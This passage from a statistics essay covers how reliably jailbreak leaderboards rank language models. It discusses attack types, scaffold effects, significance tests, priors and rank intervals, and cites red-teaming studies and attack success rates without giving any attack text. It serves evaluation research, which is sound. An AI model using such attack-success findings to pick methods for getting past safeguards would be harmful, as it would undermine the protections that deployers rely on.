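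Depending on the benchmark, the reliability coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking pairs of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models regardless of scaffold. Readers can generally trust these leaderboards to show which complete product did best, but often can't trust them to show which underlying model is best.

Hardy and colleagues then calculated that, even with an unlimited number of similar tasks, the coefficient for ranking models would never rise by more than 0.097. On one web-browsing benchmark, which already had 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75.

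The researchers also checked their method against four outside benchmarks. Estimates that adjusted for the choice of scaffold and benchmark had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the outside results, compared with 0.46 for plain average scores. Three of the four comparisons shared only six or seven models with the main data, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The interaction is also hard to measure with only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the web-browsing benchmark, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. They used log-odds instead of percentages, so the coefficients are only approximate for an ordinary leaderboard.

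The second study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), is closer in subject. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses.

Differences between the benchmarks explained 15.1% of the variation in results, but these don't affect a ranking because every model is tested on the same benchmarks. Differences between models explained 1.5%, and the interaction between models and benchmarks explained 1.9%. The models' relative safety therefore depended at least as much on the benchmark as on general differences between the models. On the flattery benchmark, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama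 4's by 18.8.

Gringras calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.251 for the overall safety score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation treated benchmarks and scaffolds as random and used five models, because the sixth lacked results for one benchmark. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise the coefficient to a projected 0.51.

The estimate changed a lot with the choice of data. It rose to 0.58 without the flattery benchmark, and fell to zero when Gringras put back the responses the study had excluded. Even 60,000 responses were not enough to tell whether the overall score was nearly worthless or quite good. With five models and four benchmarks, the variances are hard to estimate, and more questions would not have helped much.

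A tester planning a jailbreak ranking could run a small pilot to estimate these variances before choosing the full design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this for language-model tests in general, but warns that the resulting advice depends on which prompts and judges the pilot includes, so it should be treated as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule. For a jailbreak ranking, the advice would also depend on which attack types the pilot includes.

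### Attack types are not a random sample

The formula assumes that the k attack types are a random sample from the population the claim is about. But testers choose attacks because they are well known, come with usable code, or are cheap to run. Scaffolds are not randomly sampled either. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that developers select them and often build a scaffold alongside the benchmark it will run on. FAR.AI drew its candidate jailbreaks at random, but from combinations of 67 techniques it had chosen.

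This objection casts more doubt on the numbers than on the conclusion. If developers train their models to resist published attacks, for example, a model's lead may be larger under those attacks than under new ones. Neither more requests nor more attack types from the same literature would shrink that bias, so the calculated ceiling would be too optimistic.

A tester who deliberately picks one attack from each of several very different classes may also cover the population better than one who draws the same number at random and happens to get several similar attacks. The standard formula would then overstate the error, but it would still be a mistake to estimate the error from the number of requests alone.

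A second objection is that researchers choose where one attack type ends and another begins. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco counted six ready-made ways of altering a request, including encodings and role-play, as one attack type, but counted tree search and iterative refinement as two, although both rewrite prompts in response to refusals. Someone else could sort the same attacks into three types or nine.

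Settings make it even harder to separate attack types, because the same attack under two very different settings could reasonably count as two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna. With the original settings, one led the other by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after they changed the number of responses each attack could use and the number of searches one of them ran.

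If k is a matter of convention, can a tester raise the ceiling simply by splitting the attack types more finely? Not by much, because variants of one method tend to favour the same models. The solution is to divide the interaction into a part that all variants of a type share and a part that is particular to each variant. With k types and v variants of each, the interaction term becomes

V(type)/k + V(variant)/(kv)

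Suppose that 80 of the 100 units of interaction variance in the earlier example come from the attack type and 20 from the variant. Four types with one variant each have a ceiling of 0.50. Testing ten variants of each type increases the number of attacks to 40 but raises the ceiling only to 0.55. Forty different types with one variant each would raise it to 0.91. The tester still has to decide which attacks belong to the same type, but doesn't have to treat every named attack as an independent observation.

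The models in a table can overlap in the same way. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *AI Cartography* that many of the more than 4,000 entries they analysed from a leaderboard of open models were modified copies of a few originals. Treating all the entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. A jailbreak ranking with five versions of one model would similarly contain less information about V(model) than the number of models suggests.

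The most serious objection is that new attack types keep appearing, so no sample of today's attacks can be a random sample of next year's. Someone may discover a method unlike any existing one, and the old test would give no information about which models resist it. Testing more of today's attack types would support a claim about attacks broadly similar to known ones. A claim about all future attacks also requires assuming that new attacks will affect models in much the same way, which increasing k or n cannot establish.

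### Claiming less or assuming more

One way to avoid these problems is to treat the attack types as a fixed list and claim only that one model did better than another against those attacks. The interaction then becomes part of the result instead of part of the error. If model A resists persuasion unusually well and persuasion is on the list, that resistance counts in its favor. In the reliability formula, V(interaction)/k moves from the error to the quantity being measured, and the ceiling rises to 1. In the earlier example with four attack types, the coefficient becomes 0.91 with 100 requests and 0.99 with 1,000. Hardy and colleagues' high coefficients for particular model-scaffold pairs came from the same kind of change in what the ranking is about.

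If the attack types are read as a fixed list, more requests do help, and the z of 8.4 for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is the relevant figure. This reading suits a developer checking whether an update has weakened its model against known attacks. It is less useful to someone choosing a model for general robustness, who has no particular interest in tree search and persuasion.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni has described a similarly cautious approach to psychology experiments, in which researchers assume that a finding holds only in situations very like the original one. The statistician Andrew Gelman replies in the blog post *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* that even this may claim too much, because a result can be wrong about the very situation in which researchers observed it. Likewise, even the narrow claim about two attack types could be partly wrong, because Franco used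 a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 4.8.

The other approach keeps the broad claim and adds an assumption. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the gaps under different attack types as draws from one distribution with an unknown average and spread. Before the test, the analyst specifies how plausible each possible average and spread is (the prior), then updates this with the data. The result is a probability that one model is more robust on average, which is closer to what most readers want than a p-value.

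With only two attack types, however, the data contain very little information about the spread, so the answer depends mostly on the prior. The table shows this for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, assuming all average gaps were equally plausible beforehand.

| Assumed standard deviation of the gap between attack types | Probability that Opus 4.8 is more robust on average |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 95% |
| 5 points | 75% |
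| 10 points | 63% |

The observed gaps of 0.23 and 4.63 points are compatible with all three assumptions. An analyst who believes that gaps vary little between attack types can be fairly confident that Opus 4.8 is more robust, while one who believes that they vary a lot should be only slightly more confident of this than before the test. Testing more requests would barely change the analyst's confidence under any of the three assumptions.

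An analyst could base the prior for the spread on an earlier study with many attack types, such as the one with 30 attacks on ten models in the previous section, rather than guess it. That would be better than relying on two gaps if the gaps between newer models vary about as much as those between older ones. Hardy and colleagues, who use Bayesian models themselves, caution that priors can produce estimates where the data are thin but can't replace the missing comparisons. If nobody has tested two models against a third attack type, the estimate for that attack type comes from the assumptions and the results from other attacks.

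## What two, six or forty attack types can establish

Testers rarely draw attack types at random, but suppose they drew k of them randomly and independently. Suppose they also sent enough requests to tell which of two models, A and B, resisted each attack type more often. We say that model wins the attack type. Under these favourable assumptions, we can calculate what the k attack types can show about A and B.

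### Counting wins

The sign test uses only the number of wins. If a random attack type is equally likely to favour either model, A wins all k with a probability of (1/2)^k. A clean sweep by B would be just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is

2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1 − k)

With five attack types or fewer, this test can't reach the 5% level, however large the gaps are and however many requests the testers send, because even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.063. Six wins out of six give 0.031. A model that loses on one attack type needs at least nine attack types in total, since 8 wins out of 9 are significant (p = 0.039) and 7 out of 8 are not (p = 0.070). With 40 attack types, a model needs at least 27 wins.

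A low p-value doesn't show how often the order would reverse. Let q be the share of attack types in the population that B would win. A random attack type goes to A with probability 1 − q, so A wins all k with probability (1 − q)^k. As with a test in which no attack succeeds, the 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^k = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Attack types, all won by A | Two-sided p-value | Upper limit on the share that B would win |
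|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 26% |
| 40 | less than 10⁻¹¹ | 7% |
| 59 | less than 10⁻¹⁷ | 5% |

Even if A wins both of two attack types, B could still be the more robust model against three quarters of the rest.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They also solve for the sample size, which here gives k = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q), rounded up. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 straight wins, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. The rule of three, 3/k, is quicker to calculate, but Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give it only for samples above 30. For six attack types it gives 50% instead of 39%, and for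 two it gives an impossible 150%.

Carter and Woolson argue that a pilot study can accept less confidence than usual, because a false lead only results in more testing. At 75% confidence, the limit after four wins is 29% instead of 53%. That may be enough to decide which models to test on a larger scale, but it is a weak basis for naming the most robust model.

The limits in the table apply if the tester named A before the test. If the question is instead about whichever model won, 0.05 becomes 0.025, because either model could have won every time. The limit is then 52% after five wins and 46% after six, which is why the two-sided sign test needs six wins.

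Counting wins also ignores how much each one matters. In Wei and colleagues' results, the smaller Llama 2 model did better on three of the four attack types but had the worse average. Even after A wins on 59 attack types in a row, B could still do better on one type in twenty, and an attacker who is free to choose will look for those.

### Using the size of the gaps

The paired t-test also uses the size of each gap, so it can sometimes detect a difference with fewer attack types. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8 against all four attack types. The gaps were 3.50 percentage points under tree search, 2.58 under one-shot persuasion, 2.96 under iterative refinement and 0.13 under templates and encodings.

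The mean gap is 2.29 points and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the standard error is 0.75 and t is about 3.1. Four attack types give three degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.054, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap runs from −0.1 to 4.7 points. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. Fable 5 won on all four attack types, but its lead is not significant on either test.

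The reason is the small gap under templates and encodings, which hardly ever worked on either model and so left no room for a big difference. On the other three attack types alone, t would be 11.3 and the p-value 0.008. Adding the fourth win made the evidence look weaker because the win was narrow, which increased the spread of the gaps. A very large win can have the same effect. If the persuasion gap had been 12 points, the mean gap would have doubled, but t would have fallen to 1.8. Dropping templates and encodings after seeing the results would make the p-value invalid, because testers have to choose the attack types beforehand.

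A t-test on the logarithms of the four success-rate ratios, which might seem a fairer measure when rates are this low, also gives a t of about 3.1. Templates and encodings succeeded nearly five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, compared with 1.7 times as often for tree search. Persuasion is now the outlier, with a ratio of seven.

The gap for iterative refinement is the least reliable of the four because neither campaign was completed. The attack succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5, so the overall gap depends partly on which requests each campaign reached. Completing both campaigns would not have made the t-test significant, because given the other three gaps, no value for this one would bring t above 3.08. Leaving this gap out raises the p-value to 0.18.

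With more attack types, a much smaller average gap can be significant in the t-test. The gap must be at least 9 times the standard deviation of the gaps with two attack types, 1.6 times with four, 1.05 times with six and 0.32 times with forty. In the previous section's invented example, the interaction had a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives the gap between two models a standard deviation of about 14. The average gap would then have to be at least 15 points to be significant with six attack types, but only 4.5 points with forty.

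The t-test also assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution. This assumption matters most in small samples, and four values are too few to check it.

### The same problem in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often compare classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, on several data sets, usually to find out which is better in general. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out that the sample size for such a claim is the number of data sets, however many examples each one contains. There can be as few as five data sets, and there are usually well below 30. In a jailbreak comparison, the attack types correspond to data sets and the requests to examples.

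Demšar objects to the t-test because gaps on different data sets may not be comparable, a few extreme values can distort the result, and researchers with small samples can't check for normality. He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers. It ranks the gaps from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks of the gaps in each model's favour. Suppose A wins six attack types out of seven and loses only the one with the smallest gap. The rank sums are 27 and 1, and the p-value is 0.031. The sign test, which ignores the size of the gaps, gives 0.125.

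The Wilcoxon test still needs at least six attack types, because its p-value is also 2^(1 − k) when one model wins on all k of them. It also assumes that the gaps are spread symmetrically around their middle value, which is hard to check with so few attack types.

To compare the tests, Demšar repeatedly drew ten data sets from a collection of 40. The Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test found the fewest. Nobody knew which classifiers were truly better, so the experiment doesn't show which test was right most often. The result for the same two classifiers could change from one draw to the next, so he advises using as many suitable data sets as possible.

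Two of his practical recommendations carry over directly to jailbreaks:

- Count every win, including those too small to be significant individually. If one classifier were slightly ahead on all of 1,000 data sets, luck would be an absurd explanation, even if no single lead were significant.
- Split ties evenly between the two models. Ties are common among robust models, because many attack types fail against both. With four wins and two ties, A's record becomes five wins and one loss, and the p-value is 0.22.

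His table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but the exact p-value is 6.25%. The table's values fit a one-sided test, so a tester who relied on them could declare a winner with one attack type too few.

For three or more models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the models separately under each attack type, with 1 for the most robust, and then averages each model's ranks. If m models face k attack types and R_j is the average rank of model j, the test statistic is

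Q = [12k / (m(m + 1))] × [Σ R_j² − m(m + 1)²/4]

Q is zero when all the average ranks are equal and largest when the models rank in the same order under every attack type. Under both tree search and persuasion, Fable 5 ranks first, Opus 4.8 second and Fable 5.1 third. The average ranks are therefore 1, 2 and 3, and Q is 4, the highest value possible with three models and two attack types. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two random rankings match one time in six, and the p-value is 0.17 even though the two attack types agree perfectly.

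If two attack types each ranked ten models at random, the chance of both giving the same order would be about one in 3.6 million. A table with many models can therefore produce an extremely significant Friedman test from only two attack types. That result rules out that all ten models are equally robust, which few readers would have believed, but it doesn't show that the first-ranked model is more robust than the second.

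After a significant Friedman test, researchers usually compare the average ranks of each pair of models. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that the result for a pair can depend on which other models are in the table. In one of their examples, two classifiers each win on 10 of 20 data sets by the same margin, so a direct comparison gives a p-value of 1. Adding three other classifiers to the table makes the difference between the original two's average ranks significant.

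The same thing could happen in a jailbreak ranking that lists several versions of one developer's model. Suppose a table contains A, three weaker versions of A, and a rival, B. A comes second whenever B wins an attack type, but when A wins, B may come fifth, behind all the weaker versions. If that happens every time A wins, and A and B each win half the attack types, A's average rank is 1.5 and B's is 3, even though they beat each other equally often. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two models only on their own results, with the Wilcoxon or sign test. With two models, the Friedman test is the same as the sign test.

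### When attack types resemble each other

All these tests assume independent draws, as do the intervals for a model's rank on a new task that Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate from at least three tasks. But if two attack types work in similar ways and usually favour the same model, the second adds less than a full observation. Let r be the average correlation between the gaps under two attack types. The same correction as for similar requests then gives the effective number of attack types:

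k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Ten attack types with an r of 0.3 give only as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones. If A won all ten, the upper limit on reversals would be roughly 67% instead of 26%. Adding more attack types of the same sort hardly helps. Forty would be equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

That calculation assumes that all attack types are equally similar to one another, which might be true if they all came from researchers with the same habits and blind spots. Often attack types are similar mostly within groups, in which case each new group adds information. The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts 34 attacks into seven types. If the same model always won against every attack of a given type, and the types were independent, winning against all 34 would count as seven wins. The limit on reversals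 would be 35%, compared with 8% for 34 independent attacks.

The value of r is hard to estimate from a small test. Timm and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the techniques their jailbreaks use. For any two candidate jailbreaks, they divide the number of techniques that both use by the number that at least one uses, leaving out techniques that every candidate shares. Two candidates that use three techniques each and have one in common have an overlap of 1/5. If all the candidates count equally and every pair has the same overlap r, their formula for the effective number of jailbreaks reduces to the one above. Ten candidates with an overlap of 0.2 would count as 3.6 effective jailbreaks.

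They use this to adjust the cost of breaking a single model, and it would need checking before anyone used it to compare two models. Two jailbreaks may favour different models even if they have the same ingredients, or exploit the same weakness even if their ingredients differ.

### When outside knowledge justifies more confidence

A reader could object that these standards are too strict. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against one model and 2% against another, and three quite different attacks give similar results, it would be odd to stay neutral about which model is more robust because the sign test needs six attack types. People also know other things about models that a significance test on four differences in success rate leaves out.

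*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) makes a similar argument about medicine. In its example, doctors give 167 patients a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk is 1.8%. But the old agent causes such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and an analyst might reasonably expect the new one to be similar. If the analyst uses a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, the upper limit after the trial is 0.11%.

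The same method works for attack types. Suppose that, before the test, an analyst describes q, the share of attack types that B would win, by a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and b. After A wins all k attack types, the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/(b + k))

The prior therefore counts as b extra wins. Someone who thinks every value of q is equally plausible sets b to 1, and the limit after four wins is 45%. Someone who has seen that gaps this large rarely reverse might set b to 19, which means expecting B to win about 5% of attack types. The limit is then 12%, but it was already 15% before the test, so nearly all of this person's confidence comes from earlier experience.

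This makes the choice of prior important. Winkler and colleagues show that even priors meant to be neutral can give very different results in small samples. After ten trials without an event, the upper limit on the event's probability can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors the analyst uses. Analysts who rely on outside knowledge should therefore state their prior and show how the result changes with other priors.

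Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating a cautious upper limit as a best estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit for the false-positive rate made a serious disorder look less likely, giving her a 1.8% chance of having it, compared with 5.3% using the average rate implied by the data and a reasonable prior.

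For a company that has to choose between A and B, the best estimate is also more useful than the limit. If every value of q was equally plausible beforehand, its average after k straight wins for A is 1/(k + 2). After two wins, the chance that the next random attack type favours A is 75%, and after six it is 87.5%. The company should choose A in both cases, other things being equal, although only six wins would pass the sign test. Demšar similarly thinks that journals shouldn't accept or reject a new method on significance tests alone, because it may have merits that the tests can't measure.

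Beyond the test results themselves, it is most useful to know why one model resists attacks better. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences, in which one filter can catch what another misses. Such defences should also stop many untested attacks. The weaknesses they found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much the same whether the jailbreaks were random or designed by experts. Across ten combinations of model and domain, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. Both sets used the same pool of 67 techniques, however, so this is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

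Some outside knowledge is only a guess about trends, such as the expectation that a new model will be at least as robust as the one it succeeded. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Fable 5, under both attack types that Franco ran against the two models, though the newer attacking model may explain part of the difference.

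## How uncertain a model's place in the table is

Most readers of a ranking look at which model comes first or which ones make the top five. A model's place is an estimate, like the attack success rate behind it, and is often less certain than the rate because a small error in the rate can move a model past several others. Statisticians studied this problem closely in the 1990s, when governments began publishing exam results by school and death rates by surgeon, and newspapers turned the figures into league tables.

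### League tables of schools, surgeons and clinics

In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined how much of the order in such tables the data could support. One example used the final exam results of 21,654 students at 325 English schools and colleges. They adjusted for the students' earlier grades, because a school that admits stronger students will get better results however well it teaches. After this adjustment, the data could not distinguish between the two institutions in about two thirds of the pairs from a random sample of 75.

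Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also looked at 17 of the 87 heart surgeons whose results New York State had published by name. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the surgeons' death rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%. Despite this range, they could confidently place only five of the 17 surgeons in the upper or lower half.

A more careful analysis made the places even less certain. It treated the surgeons as draws from one population, which pulls each surgeon's estimated death rate toward the average, most strongly for those with few patients. This makes the estimates more accurate but also closer together, so smaller changes can reorder them. Only two surgeons then clearly belonged in one half of the ranking, both in the half with higher death rates. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that rankings can help pick out a few extreme institutions for a closer look but can't support definitive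 judgments about individual ones.

Two years later, Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, calculated a rank interval for each of 52 British fertility clinics. A rank interval is the range of places that the data leave open at a stated confidence. The clinics had carried out 25,730 treatments in a year, and their adjusted live birth rates ran from 4.9% to 23.7%. The calculation had three steps:

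1. For each clinic, draw a plausible true rate at random from a normal distribution centred on the measured rate, with a spread that reflects its standard error.
2. Rank the clinics by the rates drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of each clinic's simulated places.

The clinics clearly differed, since 18 of them were significantly above or below the national average. But only one clinic could be placed in the bottom quarter with any confidence, and only five in the top quarter. Bourne Hall, with 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom, and the interval for its rank ran from 15th to 36th. Southmead General ranked sixth from the top, but with only 82 treatments, it might not have belonged even in the top half.

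Marshall and Spiegelhalter also compared the places of 47 clinics in two successive years. With two exceptions, clinics that moved by up to 23 places had no significant change in their birth rate. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places when its birth rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. The two years' rankings still had a correlation of 0.65, so the table was informative about the broad order, though much less so about any one clinic's place.

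Jailbreak testers can send more requests, an advantage over these clinics, which can only report the patients they treated. In both fields, however, ranks in the middle of the table are less reliable. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. On average, two wordings disagreed about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The disagreements were concentrated among the four models in the middle, while the safest and the least safe kept their places. The models' responses stayed the same throughout, so the changes in ranking came from the judge alone.

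### Why overlapping intervals do not settle an order

Many tables print a confidence interval beside each score. Two models' scores can differ significantly even when these intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the models are tied. Suppose attacks succeed on 12% of 200 requests against one model and on 20% of 200 other requests against a second. The 95% intervals, 7.5% to 16.5% and 14.5% to 25.5%, overlap, but the 8-point difference has a p-value of 0.028, which is significant for a single comparison.

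Two models' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when their scores differ significantly, because errors in two independent scores partly cancel. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, standard errors, but the gap is already significant at 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. The separate intervals are even less informative when both models receive the same requests, because they leave out how often both models fail on the same request.

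Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used intervals that avoid this problem for pairs. When standard errors are equal, each interval extends 1.39 standard errors on either side of the score instead of 1.96, so two intervals just touch when the gap between the scores reaches significance. They recommended these intervals for readers with one comparison in mind, such as parents choosing between two local schools. They also saw little reason to compare each institution with the average, though many reports do so. Two schools can differ significantly from each other even if neither differs significantly from the average.

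Intervals that don't overlap can mislead as well. Two such intervals imply a p-value below about 0.006 when the standard errors are equal, which is strong evidence about a pair chosen in advance but weaker evidence about a pair noticed in a long table, where a few large gaps will appear by chance. Only the differences between models determine their order, so *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) calculates ranks from intervals for those differences.

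### Ten models and forty-five comparisons

A table of M models contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten models and 1,431 for the 54 models on Gray Swan's chemical benchmark. If all ten models were equally robust, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce 2.25 false findings on average. If each model received separate requests, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 63%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, the family being the set of comparisons. There are three common ways to keep it at 5%.

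The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, a pair counts as different only if its p-value is at most 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Holm's procedure controls the same error rate but can find more differences. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 0.05/(K − 1), the third with 0.05/(K − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. An example shows why the rising thresholds are safe. Suppose ten of the 45 pairs are really equal. Before its first mistake, the procedure can have rejected only the 35 pairs that really differ, so at least ten comparisons remain. The threshold is therefore at most 0.05/10, and the chance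 that any of the ten equal pairs has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

If ten equally robust models each have the same standard error, the gap between the best and worst measured scores will be significant by the usual rule more often than not. Tukey's procedure corrects for this by setting a threshold that the largest gap would exceed by chance only 5% of the time. For ten models, a gap must be 3.16 times its standard error to be significant, compared with 3.26 under Bonferroni and 1.96 for a single comparison. The standard version of Tukey's procedure assumes independent scores. Holm's procedure does not, so it also suits the usual jailbreak test, in which every model receives the same requests.

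All three corrections increase the number of requests a test needs. In a table of ten models, detecting a gap between true rates of 10% and 15% with 80% power takes about 680 requests per model without a correction and about 1,460 with Bonferroni. In a table of 54 models, confirming the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the chemical benchmark would take about 11,000 requests each instead of 3,500.

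### Building a rank interval

Once the significant pairs are known, a rank interval takes only counting. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe the method. With 1 as the most robust place in a table of M models, the two ends of the interval are

best place = 1 + number of models significantly better

worst place = M − number of models significantly worse

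Suppose attacks succeed against five imaginary models, A to E, at measured rates of 4%, 6%, 7%, 12% and 20%. Each model received 200 requests, and the samples are independent. The five models form ten pairs, so Holm's first threshold is 0.05/10, or 0.005.

| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 16 points | less than 0.000001 | 0.0050 | yes |
| B and E | 14 points | 0.00002 | 0.0056 | yes |
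| C and E | 13 points | 0.0001 | 0.0063 | yes |
| A and D | 8 points | 0.0029 | 0.0071 | yes |
| D and E | 8 points | 0.028 | 0.0083 | no |

The procedure stops at the fifth pair, so that pair and the five with larger p-values don't count as different. A and D differ by as many points as D and E, but only the gap between A and D is significant, because standard errors are smaller at lower success rates.

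Model A is significantly better than D and E, and no model is significantly better than A. Its best possible place is therefore 1 and its worst is 5 − 2, or 3. The other models' intervals are calculated the same way. The last column shows what the intervals would be if the testers had measured the same rates on 900 requests per model.

| Model | Success rate | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Rank interval, 200 requests | Rank interval, 900 requests |
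|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | none | D, E | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| B | 6% | none | E | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| C | 7% | none | E | 1–4 | 2–3 |
| D | 12% | A | none | 2–5 | 4 |
| E | 20% | A, B, C | none | 4–5 | 5 |

With 200 requests, Model D could hold any place except first, although attacks succeeded against it three times as often as against A. Without any correction, D's interval would have been 3–4 and E's would have been 5 alone. These intervals are narrower because they don't account for the risk of false findings among the ten comparisons.

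The larger test determines the bottom two places but only partly determines the top three. In that test, A counts as better than C under Holm's procedure but would not under Bonferroni's. The p-value for A and C would be 0.0051, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, but Holm's procedure tests this comparison eighth, with a threshold of 0.0167. Neuhof and Benjamini test each direction separately, which makes 20 tests instead of ten, but the intervals here are the same with either number of requests.

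Real tables vary widely in how precisely they place models. Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 45 models on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Each model had more than 2,000 comparisons. The interval for the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained only first place, while the next model's ran from 2 to 7. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports far more uncertainty in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics table. Its top model could have held any place from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible places each.

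### One model's place or the whole table

The 95% confidence level of a rank interval can apply either to one model named in advance or to a whole set of intervals together. For the five models above, it applies to the whole set, so with 95% confidence every model's true place lies inside its interval. This holds because all five intervals are correct if Holm's procedure makes no false finding.

An interval for one model needs fewer comparisons. Suppose a regulator had asked only about Model E before the test. Neuhof and Benjamini's method tests whether each of E's four rivals is better than E with a total error of 2.5%, and whether each is worse with the other 2.5%. D comes last in Holm's order, so its threshold is the full 0.025. The one-sided p-value for D being better than E is 0.014, so the difference is now significant and E's interval shrinks from 4–5 to 5. The same method leaves the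 other four intervals unchanged.

But anyone who relied on five such intervals could be wrong about at least one of them up to 25% of the time. In a table of 54 models, nearly three intervals could be wrong on average. The guarantee also no longer holds if the model is chosen after seeing the table, because a model that comes first has probably had some luck, as discussed in the next section.

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) uses Tukey's procedure to compute rank intervals that are valid for the whole table. Any institution whose interval starts at 1 might be the best. In the five-model example, this is true of models A, B and C.

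They applied the method to 61 Dutch hospitals that operate on abdominal aneurysms, each with at least 54 patients. When they ranked the hospitals by deaths within 30 days, the intervals covered practically the whole table. To check whether the method was simply too weak to find differences, they repeated the analysis with the type of surgery as the outcome, and this time only seven hospitals could have held first place. A separate test found no sign that the hospitals' death rates varied by more than chance. The intervals for deaths were therefore probably wide because the hospitals had very similar results, though the analysis could have missed small real differences.

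The economists Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed rank intervals for uses such as ranking neighbourhoods by social mobility, and *csranks* (2024) describes software that calculates them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues build on this work for language models. They recommend the narrower intervals for decisions about one model, such as whether a company's current chatbot is still among the five most robust, and the wider ones for decisions that depend on the order of several. A government that publishes the whole table needs the wider intervals, because it can't know which rows people will read.

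*Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) describes another way to get intervals for the whole table, which tests complete orderings instead of comparing pairs. Three institutions can stand in 13 orders if ties count, and the method keeps every order that the data don't rule out. It seemed to do better than Tukey's procedure when the institutions were close together, because it can add up several small differences. But ten models have more than 100 million possible orders, so the method depends on shortcuts.

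### Why simple resampling fails near ties

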